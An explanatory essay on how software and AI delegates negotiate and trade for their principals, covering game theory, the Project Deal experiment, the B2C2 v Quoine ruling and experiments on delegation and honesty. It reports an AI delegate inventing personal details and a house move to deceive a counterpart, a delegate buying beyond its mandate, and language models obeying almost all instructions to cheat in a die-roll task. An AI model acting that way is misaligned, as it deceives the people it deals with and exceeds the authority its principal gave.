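# Software agents that act for others in strategic settings: how delegated strategies differ from their principals' own choices

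## What does it mean to play a game through a program?

A software delegate is a program that acts for a person or organisation, called its principal, in dealings with other parties, such as haggling over a supply contract or bidding in an auction. Economists usually call the two parties principal and agent, but computer scientists call almost any autonomous program an agent, so "delegate" is clearer. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economic study of markets with AI agents, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues count anyone who deploys such a system as a principal. That includes a shop whose AI assistant talks to customers and a traveller who sends a program to look for a cheap flight.

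People have used simple software delegates for decades. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Tennenholtz gave eBay's proxy bidders, which bid according to a user's instructions, as perhaps the most famous case. Automated bidders now buy much of the advertising space on the web, and many online sellers use software to set their prices.

Language models have also brought delegates into negotiation. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use such delegates for supplier deals at scale, according to an MIT announcement (GlobeNewswire, 2026). Walmart's delegates, supplied by Pactum, negotiate payment terms and price discounts, according to Procurement Magazine (2026). An older Fox Business article, *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*, gives Pactum's own early figures of 2,000 simultaneous supplier talks and an average saving of 3%.

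Delegates also shop, though Shahidi and colleagues call their performance imperfect. Walmart (2025) describes an assistant that helps customers from discovery to purchase. Its principal is Walmart, though customers may feel otherwise. In Project Deal, an experiment inside the AI company Anthropic, delegates bought and sold goods for 69 employees with no human stepping in. They closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000, according to Exame's *Duas IAs podem fechar um acordo sozinhas?* (2026). PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) notes that companies are still working out how much authority to give such software.

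### Games and strategies

In all these cases, each party's result depends partly on what the others do. Game theorists call any such situation a game. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* formally defines a game as two or more players, each with a set of strategies and a payoff function. A payoff is a number assigned to an outcome, and it is higher the more the player prefers that outcome. Payoffs can reflect preferences about things other than money, such as a buyer's wish for a small supplier to survive. When chance affects the outcome, players compare expected payoffs, which are averages weighted by probability.

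The word "strategy" has a stricter meaning here than in ordinary speech. It is a complete plan for what a player will do in every situation that could arise. Kuhn (2003), in *Lectures on the Theory of Games*, dates the birth of the theory to a 1928 paper on parlour games by the mathematician John von Neumann, who by 1926 had posed its central problem of how one player among several must play to get the most favourable result. Most games unfold over many moves, and a good move depends on everything that came before. Von Neumann dealt with this by moving all the decisions to the start. If each player writes down a strategy before play begins and hands it to an umpire, the umpire can play the whole game without consulting anyone. However long the game, each player now makes only one choice, which is the plan to hand in, and one can write the game as a table with a payoff for every combination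 of plans. This table is the game's normal form.

A chess program can carry out the kind of complete plan that a human player could only imagine writing down. *Game Theory*, by Maschler, Solan and Zamir, introduces the concept of a strategy by supposing that someone wants to program a computer to play chess. The program must specify what to do in any situation it might meet, and a full plan for that is a strategy. The book defines a strategy as a function that takes the whole sequence of board positions so far and returns a position that one legal move can reach. The function needs the whole sequence because different sequences can lead to the same position and the rules sometimes depend on the past. For example, a player may claim a draw when a position comes up for the third time. Once White and Black have each fixed a function, the two functions determine the entire game. White's function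 takes the opening position and returns the position after White's first move, Black's function takes those two positions and returns the position after Black's reply, and so on to the end.

Even very small games can have an enormous number of strategies. A player who faces ten decision points with ten options at each has ten billion (10¹⁰) strategies. A one-line program ("always take the first option") specifies exactly one of them. So a principal can hand over a complete plan after examining very little of what it prescribes.

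Many principals supply only an instruction, such as code, a spending limit or a paragraph of text, and the rest of the plan comes from software that somebody else built. For example, Vertice (2026) sells a delegate called Ana that negotiates software purchases. The customer can say which outcomes matter most, such as price or contract length, supply the history with the vendor and set the tone. Ana can then run the whole negotiation, or a human can review each round. These short instructions cannot cover every offer a vendor might make, so the strategy, in von Neumann's sense, also includes everything in the software that determines how Ana responds. The customer sees this strategy only as run-time behaviour, meaning what the delegate does once it meets the other side. Language models also usually pick their words partly at random, so the plan fixes the probabilities of different replies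 rather than a single reply.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard example of a game that goes badly for everyone is the prisoner's dilemma. Tennenholtz tells it about two programmers, each of whom decides whether to open some private disk space to public use. Opening it is "cooperating" and keeping it closed is "defecting". Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does best by defecting while the other cooperates. With numbers that fit this ordering, and with the row player's payoff first, the game looks like this:

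| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other programmer cooperates, defecting earns 4 points and cooperating earns 3. If the other programmer defects, defecting earns 1 point and cooperating earns 0. Defecting is better by one point either way, so game theorists say that it strictly dominates cooperating. Two players who reason like this get 1 point each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had cooperated.

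Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own, though the outcome can still be bad for all of them. It is the only equilibrium in this game, because in each of the other three cells a player who cooperates would gain a point by defecting.

### Choosing the delegate is a move too

When the two programmers send programs to play for them, the principals first choose their delegates, and then the delegates play. The principals' choice is itself a game, called the design game. Each move is the choice of a delegate or an instruction, and the payoffs are what the principals get once the delegates have played. Tennenholtz likewise treats a program as a strategy in a higher-level game.

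If the only programs available are "cooperate" and "defect", the design game has the same payoff table and the same bad equilibrium as the prisoner's dilemma. Delegation can change the outcome substantially when more programs are available, even if the delegates still play only prisoner's dilemmas.

Suppose the programs play ten rounds and can see each other's earlier moves, and each principal chooses between two programs. One always defects. The other, tit for tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other side's last move. Two copies of tit for tat cooperate throughout and earn 30 each, while two constant defectors earn 10 each. When a constant defector meets tit for tat, the defector gets 4 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 13, and tit for tat gets 9. A principal who expects to face tit for tat should therefore send tit for tat (30 against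 13), and one who expects a constant defector should send a constant defector (10 against 9). Both pairs of identical programs are equilibria, but each principal earns three times as much when both send tit for tat.

Whether a pair of tit-for-tat programs is an equilibrium depends on which programs are on the menu. If a third program plays tit for tat for nine rounds and defects in the tenth, it earns 31 against tit for tat, one point more than tit for tat earns against itself. A pair of tit-for-tat programs is then no longer an equilibrium, but a pair of the new programs is, and each earns 28. The menu grows much larger if programs can read one another's code as well as one another's moves.

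The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran design games of this kind around 1980, as prisoner's dilemma tournaments. A team led by Michelle Vaccaro at MIT has since run one for negotiation, which the GlobeNewswire announcement describes. Entrants from over 40 countries created delegates, which then met in more than 180,000 negotiations. Once the delegates were running, the entrants could do nothing more. One entrant had told a delegate to use "ruthless tactics" and to care only about winning. Other delegates routinely walked away from it, so many of its talks ended without a deal and it struggled to claim value. The same instruction would presumably have done better against delegates that never walk away, so choosing an instruction is a strategic decision.

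### A worked design game

Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, give the design game a general form. Each principal *i* has a set of available delegates, which may differ in their underlying language model, prompt, training or tools. When every principal has chosen, the choices form a profile *a*, and principal *i* receives *uᵢ(a)*. This is the expected payoff when those delegates meet, averaged over the randomness in their behaviour and in the market, with the cost of building and running the delegate taken off. A profile *a\** is a Nash equilibrium if, for every principal *i* and every other delegate *aᵢ′* that this principal could have sent,

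*uᵢ(a\*) ≥ uᵢ(aᵢ′, a\*₋ᵢ)*,

where *a\*₋ᵢ* stands for the choices of all the other principals.

Their main example is contract bargaining between two principals. Principal 1 picks a strong, expensive model or a cheap one. Principal 2 makes the same choice and also decides whether to add a tool that looks up market prices. The delegates' deal creates a joint surplus *S*, of which principal *i* gets a share *αᵢ* and pays a cost *cᵢ*:

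*uᵢ = αᵢS − cᵢ*

Stronger models make the surplus larger. So does the tool, slightly, but it also moves bargaining power towards Principal 2. The payoffs come out as follows, with Principal 1's first:

| | Principal 1: strong | Principal 1: cheap |
|---|---|---|
| **Principal 2: strong, no tool** | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
| **Principal 2: cheap, no tool** | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
| **Principal 2: strong, tool** | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
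| **Principal 2: cheap, tool** | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

Principal 1 does better with the cheap model in every row. Principal 2 does best with the cheap model plus the tool in both columns. The only equilibrium is therefore the bottom right cell, where each gets 3.90. If both had used strong models and Principal 2 had left out the tool, they would have got 3.91 and 4.23. That is the only cell in the table that is a Pareto improvement on the equilibrium, meaning that it leaves nobody worse off and somebody better off.

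The better outcome does not hold because each principal pays the full price of its own model but shares the benefit with the other side, so both buy too little. Under the formulas behind the table, the surplus with two strong models and no tool is 14.22. If Principal 1 switches to the cheap model, it saves 2.40 in costs and loses 1.46 from its share of the surplus, so it comes out 0.93 ahead, while Principal 2 loses 1.99.

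The tool, by contrast, is a waste for the two principals taken together when both models are cheap, because it adds 0.24 to the surplus and costs 0.91. Principal 2 uses it anyway because it raises Principal 2's share of the surplus by about 8 percentage points. Principal 2 gains 0.05 on net, and Principal 1 loses 0.72. Two cheap models without the tool would give the highest total in the table, 8.47 against 7.80 in equilibrium, but Principal 2 would get only 3.85 and would have no reason to give up the tool unless somebody compensated it. Madmon and Tennenholtz use the example to argue for mediators, which might, for instance, restrict the designs that principals may deploy.

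The example proves that such a trap is possible, but it doesn't show how common traps are, since Madmon and Tennenholtz chose the parameters to produce one. Some of the margins are also very small. Before rounding, Principal 1 gains only 0.006 by moving from the equilibrium to the better cell, and that gain would disappear if the strong model cost 0.01 more. The general concern does not depend on these numbers, however, and Shahidi and colleagues also warn that adopting delegates can be rational for each consumer and firm and still lead to a poor outcome overall.

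Some evidence suggests that the choice of model affects principals' results in practice. Exame reports that in Project Deal tests that assigned models at random, delegates running on Anthropic's larger Claude Opus model closed about two more deals on average than those running on the smaller Claude Haiku. The employees they represented did not always notice the difference.

This is a difficulty for the model of the design game, which assumes that principals know the payoffs in the table. Filling in the table requires knowing how each delegate will behave against each of the others. A minute of arithmetic is enough for tit for tat, but predicting how two language models will bargain over a contract takes experiments. A principal who has only read the delegate's instruction may be badly wrong about what it will do.

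## Where can a program's behaviour part from its principal's choice?

A principal turns a preference into an instruction for a program. The program's behaviour when it interacts with the other players then leads to an outcome. Imas, Lee and Misra describe much the same chain in *Agentic Interactions* and compare the written prompt to an incomplete contract, which cannot cover every contingency.

Project Deal, a marketplace for Anthropic's employees, followed this chain closely. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the model Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what to buy and sell, and the answers shaped a prompt for that person's delegate. After the delegates made their deals, the employees met to swap the goods.

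### What can change along the way

A program's behaviour can differ from its principal's choice when the instructions don't fully capture the principal's preferences. One employee's software agent got him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. It had judged his taste well, but apparently nobody had told it he didn't want a second one. People can't list everything that matters to them, and they tend to leave out what seems too obvious to mention.

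An instruction can also become wrong after the principal gives it. Suppose a collector tells an automatic bidder on Monday to go up to $200 for a camera, and hears on Wednesday that the shutter sticks. If the collector can no longer change the instruction, the program will still bid up to $200. More careful wording would help only if the collector had foreseen such news and the program could receive it.

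A delegate's built-in tendencies can also make its behaviour differ from its principal's choice. In Project Deal, the larger Opus model sold one person's broken folding bike for $65, while the smaller Haiku model sold it to the same buyer for $38. Another delegate, arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, made up personal details and blamed a late reply on moving house. Anthropic suspects that the model was playing the part of a person chatting online, which no principal had asked it to do.

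Finally, the outcome depends on how the other side reacts. Opus sellers got $18.63 on average from Opus buyers and $24.18 from Haiku buyers. The goods in the two groups may have differed, so the buyer's model may not explain the whole gap.

### Accidents and departures that the principal wants

A program can depart from its principal's choice without failing. Some bidders set a ceiling because they know they get carried away in the last minute of an auction. If the ceiling is $200 and the bidder would have gone to $230 while watching, the program works as intended when it stops at $200.

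One way to tell the two kinds apart is to ask whether the principal would have given the same instruction knowing that this situation might arise and what the program would do in it. The bidder would have, but the man with two snowboards presumably would not. Asking what the principal would do on the spot doesn't separate the cases, because the program departs from that choice in both.

A principal may also want a program to act differently than they would because of the effect this has on other people. Some principals even choose a delegate whose aims differ from their own, but a simple rule is enough to produce the effect.

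### Ten units to divide

In the ultimatum game, a proposer and a responder divide ten units. The proposer offers the responder a whole number of units, *x*. If the responder accepts, the proposer keeps 10 − *x*, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. Suppose the responder cares only about how many units she gets. If she decided on the spot, she would accept any offer above zero, in line with what Zamir calls a basic rationality assumption, that people prefer any amount of money to none. But she has sent a program that rejects every offer below 4, and she cannot overrule it.

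If the proposer knows nothing about the program and offers 2, the program refuses and its principal gets 0. She would have accepted the 2, so the rule leaves her 2 units worse off.

Now suppose the proposer knows the rule. Any offer below 4 leaves the proposer with nothing, an offer of 4 leaves 6, and an offer of 5 leaves 5, so the best offer is 4, which the program accepts. If the proposer had instead known that the principal would answer in person and take anything, the best offer would have been 1, so the rule earns the principal 3 more units than she would have received by answering herself.

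| Responder's earnings | Proposer does not know who answers, and offers 2 | Proposer knows who answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Program that rejects offers below 4** | 0 | 4 |
| **Principal deciding on the spot** | 2 | 1 |

Whether she should send the program depends on the probability *p* that the proposer knows. The program earns 4*p* on average. If she decides in person, she earns an average of 2(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 2 − *p*. The program does better when *p* is above 0.4.

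A proposer who knows the rule offers 4, and the program accepts, as its principal would. Someone who watched only the run-time behaviour would therefore see no divergence. The two plans differ only in how they respond to offers of 1, 2 and 3. Those offers are never made, but the proposer offers 4 because the program would refuse them.

The rule works only as a commitment, a choice that its maker cannot revise later. If the proposer knows that the principal can step in after a refusal, the best offer falls back to 1.

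An even stricter rule can earn more against a proposer who adapts to it, but it can earn nothing against one who has also sent a program with a fixed rule. A proposer who knows that the program rejects everything below 9 does best to offer 9 and keep 1. But if the proposer has sent a program that never offers more than 5, a threshold of 9 earns nothing, while a threshold of 5 could earn 5.

### Choosing a rule and choosing an act

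Aumann (2017), in *Rule Rationality*, uses an ultimatum game with $100 to divide to distinguish act rationality from rule rationality. An act-rational person chooses the best act in each situation, while a rule-rational person chooses, for each kind of situation, a rule that is best overall, though not necessarily every time. The first would accept an offer of $20, but someone following a rule such as "Don't let people kick you in the stomach!" would refuse it.

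In the experiments that Aumann summarises, responders usually refused splits of 80–20. Aumann's explanation is that evolution and learning have given people rules that usually serve them well, and that feelings such as pride make them stick to those rules even in a one-off game with a stranger. If so, many principals would turn down 2 units out of 10 in person, and a program that does the same makes the choice they would have made.

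The people in Aumann's account mostly follow their rules without thinking about them, but a principal who writes a program has to choose a rule knowingly, because the program must be ready before the situation arises. It makes sense to judge such a rule by its results across all the situations it may meet, as in the comparison of 4*p* with 2 − *p*, though a rule that does well overall can still produce a terrible result in one of them.

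### B2C2 v Quoine

A program's behaviour departed from its principal's choice on a cryptocurrency exchange in 2017, and the Singapore Court of Appeal decided the resulting dispute in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes the case as a leading common-law authority on who is responsible for what a trading algorithm does.

Quoine ran the exchange, and B2C2 was a market-maker on it, offering both to buy and to sell and earning the difference between its two prices. B2C2 traded through software with very little human involvement, and Maxime Boonen, one of B2C2's directors, had written nearly all of the code. The software calculated its prices from the 20 best orders already on the exchange. It would have stopped without usable orders, so Boonen made it always add an artificial price of its own, known as a "deep price".

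*B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), the trial judgment of the Singapore International Commercial Court, describes how Boonen chose the deep price for selling. The first was close to infinity, and a later one came to about 50 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency. In June 2016 Boonen lowered it to 10 bitcoin. The price had to be low enough that an exchange would not reject the order, and high enough that B2C2 "would not regret it" if somebody accepted.

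On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update its own market-making program, which did about 98% of the market-making on its exchange. The program lost access to outside prices and stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin. Over the next six days the old orders ran down. On the night of 19 April the exchange's software calculated from a nearly empty order book that two customers who had borrowed ether, a trading firm called Pulsar and a Mr Tomita, might not be able to repay it. The software began buying ether on their behalf at the best available price, however high.

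Pulsar's purchases started at 0.03949 bitcoin per ether, close to the going rate of about 0.04. By 11.31 pm they had used up Quoine's old orders and moved on to other traders' offers, at prices from 0.05 to 1. At 11.52 pm B2C2's software, which by then was working from the deep price, placed offers at 9.99999 and 10, and the exchange matched them. In all, B2C2 sold the two customers 309.2518 ether for 3,092.517116 bitcoin, about 250 times the roughly 12.4 bitcoin it was worth at the going rate. Pulsar had only about 13.5 bitcoin in its account. The exchange did not check whether customers could pay, which its chief technology officer admitted was an oversight in the design.

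At 6.15 the next morning Boonen sent Quoine an urgent email about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled the trades that day. B2C2 sued because filled orders were irreversible under the exchange's terms. Four weeks earlier Quoine had posted a notice on its website that it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", but the courts held that the notice was not part of the contract.

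### Whose knowledge, and when

Quoine's main defence was mistake. In Singapore a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other party actually knew of the mistake. A court can also set a contract aside if the other party ought to have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. These rules assume that somebody on each side has the contract in mind while making it. Here neither B2C2 nor the two customers knew about the contracts until after they were made.

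Four of the five judges reasoned that, to find out what lay behind an output, a court has to work backwards to the person who wrote the program. The software was deterministic, meaning that the same input always gave the same output, so it could do only what Boonen had programmed it to do. The relevant period runs from the programming up to the moment of the contract. If it ended with the programming, a court would have to disregard the knowledge of someone who later discovered the other side's mistake and left the program running to profit from it.

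The majority then asked whether Boonen, when he set the deep price, knew or ought to have known that only a party acting under a mistake would accept it, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. It accepted the trial judge's finding that he did not. Boonen had wanted to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 in extreme conditions. He had thought such trades unlikely and had not considered customers who trade on borrowed money. He also did not know about Quoine's fault until the trades were over. The email showed only what he thought the next morning, which was too late to matter, and the majority thought it suggested surprise rather than a plan.

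The majority also doubted that there was any mistake about a term of the customers' contracts with B2C2. Both sides' programs had produced prices as they were designed to. The customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would not fail, but that assumption was not a term of the contracts.

Quoine had asked the judges to imagine the parties meeting on a trading floor just before the deal. The majority called this wholly artificial. The parties had chosen to trade through programs and had not agreed on a final chance to review the terms. B2C2 therefore won on breach of contract, although it lost a separate claim that Quoine had held the bitcoin on trust.

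Jonathan Mance, the fifth judge, agreed that there was no mistake about a term but would have let Quoine cancel the trades under the more flexible rules of equity. He asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. He concluded that the trader could only have thought that something had gone badly wrong, and that Boonen's email proved B2C2 had seen this at once. Mance objected that the majority's approach requires a court to ask whether every trade that might ever happen at the deep price would be a mistake, and ignores the state of the market on the night in question. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", he wrote, and people who use them do not accept every consequence of a breakdown. He did not consider Quoine's carelessness decisive, since the same thing could have happened if a mouse had eaten a cable.

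In Aumann's terms, the majority judged the rule, while Mance judged the act. Boonen had sensible reasons for choosing a rule that applied whenever the order book was too thin, but nobody had chosen to sell ether at 250 times the market rate to customers of a broken exchange. The rule could not distinguish a broken exchange from a real upheaval in the market, because the order book can be equally empty in both cases. A person could have distinguished them almost immediately, since B2C2 was connected to 15 exchanges.

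B2C2 would no doubt also have liked the price if it had been deciding at the time. Its program differed from a human seller mainly in what it could detect, and its inability to recognise the mistake helped B2C2 in court. Two academic critics of the trial judgment, Low and Mik, had warned that firms might escape the law of mistake altogether by automating their contracts. The majority's test does catch programs designed to exploit mistakes, and operators who learn of a mistake and do nothing. But a firm that seldom checks its programs will seldom learn of a mistake, so it is unlikely to be caught in the second way.

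One argument for the majority, drawn from the ten-unit example, is that a rule changes the other side's behaviour only if nobody can reopen the result later because it looks unreasonable. The argument is weak on these facts, since no one on the other side knew about the deep price or made a better offer because of it. Mance's exception would therefore have deprived B2C2 of a windfall without reducing its bargaining power.

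A stronger reason to treat trades as final is that further trades follow quickly. Before Quoine reversed the deals, B2C2's software had already resold slightly under a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges. Mance replied that equity can refuse to undo a contract when doing so would harm innocent third parties, and nobody had argued that it would here. His answer seems right for this case, but it would leave traders less certain about which deals will stand.

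### When no programmer chose the response

The majority's method works only if the programmer's reasons can explain the program's output. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) cites a legal scholar, Yeo, who argues that the ruling depends on the software being deterministic. For a program that learns its behaviour, Yeo suggests adapting the law of agency, treating the programmer as the principal and the program as the agent. The Singapore International Commercial Court also expected the law to develop further for machines that might have a mind of their own.

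Several parties may have shaped a language-model delegate, and possibly none of them considered the situation in which it made its deal. Boonen could explain to a court why the number was 10, but nobody could explain the invented house move in Project Deal in that way. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that attributing a programmer's intention to a system is a fiction, which becomes more strained the further the system's actions diverge from what its developer or deployer considered.

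*Governing AI Agents* (2025) likewise rejects the old view that a machine simply responds to its programming, since AI systems can already deceive people and strategically withhold information. It also cites Ayres and Balkin's argument that courts can apply objective standards to hold people liable for what such systems do, even though the systems have no intentions. This approach is closer to Mance's reasonable-trader standard than to the majority's inquiry into what Boonen knew.

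It is easier to decide whose action it was. An article in UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, a template for national legislation from the UN's trade-law commission, attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. An unexpected outcome is not enough to change that. Under this rule, the second snowboard would count as the employee's own purchase. But the article leaves the legal consequences to other rules, so it does not settle whose knowledge matters when one side pleads a mistake.

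It may not settle whether the employee is bound, either. Legal IT Insider's *Anthropic’s AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment* points out that the delegates had a general mandate from a brief interview but no permission for any specific deal, and that buying the snowboard arguably exceeded that mandate. Businesses can deal with some of these questions in advance by contract. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) have drafted terms for this purpose in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*. The European Law Institute had not yet approved them in May 2026.

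## Do people choose differently when they instruct a program?

Someone who instructs a delegate has to decide before knowing what the other side will do. Experimental economists have asked people to decide this way since 1967, when Reinhard Selten proposed the strategy method. Under this method, a responder says in advance how to react to each move the other player might make, instead of seeing the move first as in an ordinary experiment. The experimenter then carries out the response that applies.

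The strategy method produces much more data than waiting for real choices. In *The strategy versus the direct-response method*, Brandts and Charness (2011) give the example of a game in which the first mover could either take 550 points for each player or let the responder choose between two other outcomes. Only 5 of 66 first movers let the responder choose, so waiting for real choices would have produced five responses instead of the 66 that the strategy method collected.

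In standard game theory, people should make the same decisions whether they react directly or plan ahead. Brandts and Charness found 29 comparisons of the two methods, of which 16 showed no difference, 4 showed a difference and 9 were mixed. This count may make the methods look more alike than they are, because a small experiment can easily miss a real difference. In one trust game, 8 of 19 responders cooperated when they reacted directly and 5 of 19 when they planned ahead, which could be chance or a large effect. *Invariance of equilibrium to the strategy method I* gives a more critical reading of the same survey, noting that a considerable fraction of the studies reported differences big enough to matter economically.

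The clearest differences in the survey concern punishment. In one experiment, 56% of people paid to punish a player who had deceived and then exploited them, but only 28% of those who planned ahead chose to do so. In another, 42% punished a selfish move they had just seen, but nobody chose in advance to punish it. In all five studies on punishment or refusal, people did less of it when they decided in advance, a result that would occur by chance one time in 32 if either direction were equally likely in each study.

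A much larger experiment has since weakened this conclusion for simple games. *Strategy vs. direct-response method* (2026) reports on more than 8,000 people who played either a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first or a small ultimatum game. Planning ahead did not change how often responders rewarded cooperation or refused unfair offers, but it made them less likely to reward defection or refuse fair offers, choices that look like mistakes. In games this simple, planning seems to make people more careful without changing what they want.

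### Bargaining and cooperating through a program

*Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2018) compared direct play with programming in four online experiments. In the first three, participants programmed by filling in a form, so the program did exactly what they had specified. In the first experiment, 197 people divided 20 lottery tickets in the ultimatum game and in a variant where the proposer keeps their share even if the responder refuses. Across both games, people offered an average of 7.22 tickets when they used a program and 6.39 when they made the offer themselves. They also offered less to someone represented by a program (6.34 tickets) than to someone who played directly (7.27). A principal who uses a program may therefore give more and receive less.

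In the second experiment, 198 people responded to offers of only 2 or 3 tickets out of 20. They accepted 62% of the time when they answered directly and 39% of the time when they programmed the answer. The third experiment, with 300 people, added a group who planned their answers without a program. Acceptance was 45% with a program, 46% with a plan alone and 60% in direct play, so planning seems to account for the whole difference.

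These refusals are hard to reconcile with the survey, where planning made people punish less, and with the 8,000-person experiment, where planning made no difference to how people responded to unfair offers. One possible reason is that the planners in de Melo and colleagues' study filled in an answer for every offer from 0 to 20. An offer of 2 may look worse in a list that also contains an offer of 10.

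The fourth experiment used a longer negotiation. Ninety-six people tried to sell mobile phones to a buyer who, unknown to them, followed a script of very low offers. Some negotiated directly, and others used a program that they had trained by answering sample offers. Of those who used a program, 23% reached a deal, compared with 44% of those who negotiated directly. They also reduced their demands by an average of 80 points, compared with 266 for direct negotiators.

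De Melo and colleagues interpret this as a greater concern for fairness, but principals got no lottery tickets without a deal, so many of them lost out by being tough. As in the ten-unit game, a tough rule did not help against someone who did not adapt to it.

*Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2019), by the same team, reports that people cooperated more when they programmed a self-driving car in advance than when they decided on the spot. Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* describes the first experiment, in which 96 Americans played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma in groups of four. Each chose whether to run the air conditioning after the car stopped, which made them more comfortable but harmed the environment. Half made the choice on the spot and half programmed the car beforehand, and the programmers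 were significantly more likely to turn the air conditioning off. In later experiments the difference persisted even when people could change their minds at any time, and it did not depend on how cooperative the others were.

The USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* reports that the researchers had expected people to become more selfish when programming a machine, as some earlier work on human intermediaries had suggested. Their explanation, which Cosmos' *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition* also reports, is that programming makes short-term selfish rewards less prominent.

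*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) studied groups of six. Each player starts with 40 units of money and gives 0, 2 or 4 to a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reaches the target of 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it doesn't, there is a 90% chance that everyone loses it. The group reaches the target exactly if everyone gives 2 every round, but each player would rather let the others pay.

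When people played for themselves, 8 of 12 groups succeeded. When each person picked one of five ready-made delegates, 13 of 15 groups did, and when each set the parameters of their own delegate, 7 of 8 did. With so few groups, chance could easily produce a gap this large. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.2 when the two kinds of delegation are pooled. The groups without delegates also came from an earlier experiment. Payoffs varied more with delegates, so the benefits were less equal.

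### Do programs behave like their authors?

Some computer scientists hoped to use people's programs as cheap substitutes for the people, for example to test the pricing rules of an electronic marketplace. This works only if the programs behave as those people would. De Melo and colleagues reviewed this research in 2018 and found mixed results. Programs matched people's behaviour in some economic exchanges and parking simulations. But Grosz and colleagues found that people demanded more in a negotiation when they acted through a program, and Elmalech, Sarne and Agmon found that people's programs behaved more like the rational player of game theory than the people did when they played directly.

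Brandts and Charness describe several experiments that give a more direct comparison because the same person first plans and then acts. In an ultimatum game, responders stated the lowest offer they would take and could change their answer after seeing the real offer, but did so only 6% of the time. In a search task, people's decisions by hand matched their own earlier strategies in 91.8% of cases. These figures may overstate how closely plans match choices, since people who have just written down a plan may stick to it to be consistent.

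In a third experiment, players departed from their stated strategy more often when they received advice. They did so in 3 of 31 choices without advice, and in 8 of 30 when the experimenters recommended a harsh rule, under which a player stops cooperating for good once somebody defects. Typically, people had adopted the rule and then relented. The numbers are small, but the problem matters for delegation because a program will keep applying the rule after its user would have relented.

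People's instructions may also depend on their recent experience. Mell, Lucas and Gratch found that interacting with an artificial agent can greatly change which negotiating tactics people endorse. A principal's instructions may therefore poorly predict what the same person would write a week later.

### Cheating through a program

Delegation looks much worse in the experiments of Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Participants saw ten die rolls and received one cent for each point reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who always reported a six earned 60. In the first study, 597 people were divided at random between reporting for themselves and three ways of instructing a program:

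| Who reports | What the participant does | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| **Participant** | Reports each roll | About 95% |
| **Program with rules** | Says what to report for each of the six numbers | About 75% |
| **Program trained on examples** | Picks one of three sets of sample reports | About 50% |
| **Program with a goal** | Sets a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

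A second study, with 801 people, made delegation optional. About half chose to delegate, and their honesty was almost the same as in the first study.

The figure for the dial probably exaggerates how many people set out to cheat. The dial had seven settings, and Köbis and colleagues counted only the one at the accuracy end as honest. Random choices would have counted as honest 14% of the time, about as often as the participants' actual choices did. The 95% figure may be unusually high because the rolls appeared on a screen, which tends to make people more honest than rolling a die in private. But the main results also held when the researchers analyzed the size of the reported numbers instead of these categories, so the dial does seem to have encouraged dishonesty.

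Köbis and colleagues then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language, for both a person and a language model. The participants classified about 25% of the instructions as asking for some cheating, and instructions for people and for machines did not differ significantly. In a similar experiment on reporting income for tax, people who instructed a machine wanted it to declare 82.9% of their income, and those who instructed a person wanted 85.0%.

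The larger difference was in how often the agents obeyed. In the die-roll task, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98% of the instructions to cheat fully, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%. Across the two tasks, human agents obeyed only about 25% to 40% of such instructions, even though refusing cost them money. Delegating to these older models therefore mostly removed the risk of refusal that a principal faces when asking a person to cheat. The most effective remedy was an explicit ban on misreporting, added at the end of the principal's instruction.

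### Why cooperation rises in some experiments and honesty falls in others

Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, still list the effect of delegation on cooperation and honesty as an open question. Much of the disagreement between studies may arise because they differ in how far people are from the moment of action, whether people have to think in general rules, and how vague their instructions can be.

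The experiments on shared costs fit quite well with the idea that people choose differently because instructing a program distances them from the moment. When people played the collective-risk game themselves, members of failing groups increasingly gave nothing between the fourth and sixth rounds. Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that people react to feeling betrayed, and that delegating prevents this because the program follows the plan. In the car experiment, people who could change their minds still cooperated more, which suggests that being locked in isn't essential.

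But the people in Köbis and colleagues' experiments also gave their instructions in advance, and they cheated more. Perhaps distance from the decision weakens whatever feeling is strongest at the time. That would help a group when the feeling is resentment but do harm when it is shame about lying. This does not easily explain why de Melo and colleagues' responders refused more bad offers when they planned ahead, since their anger would presumably have been weaker then.

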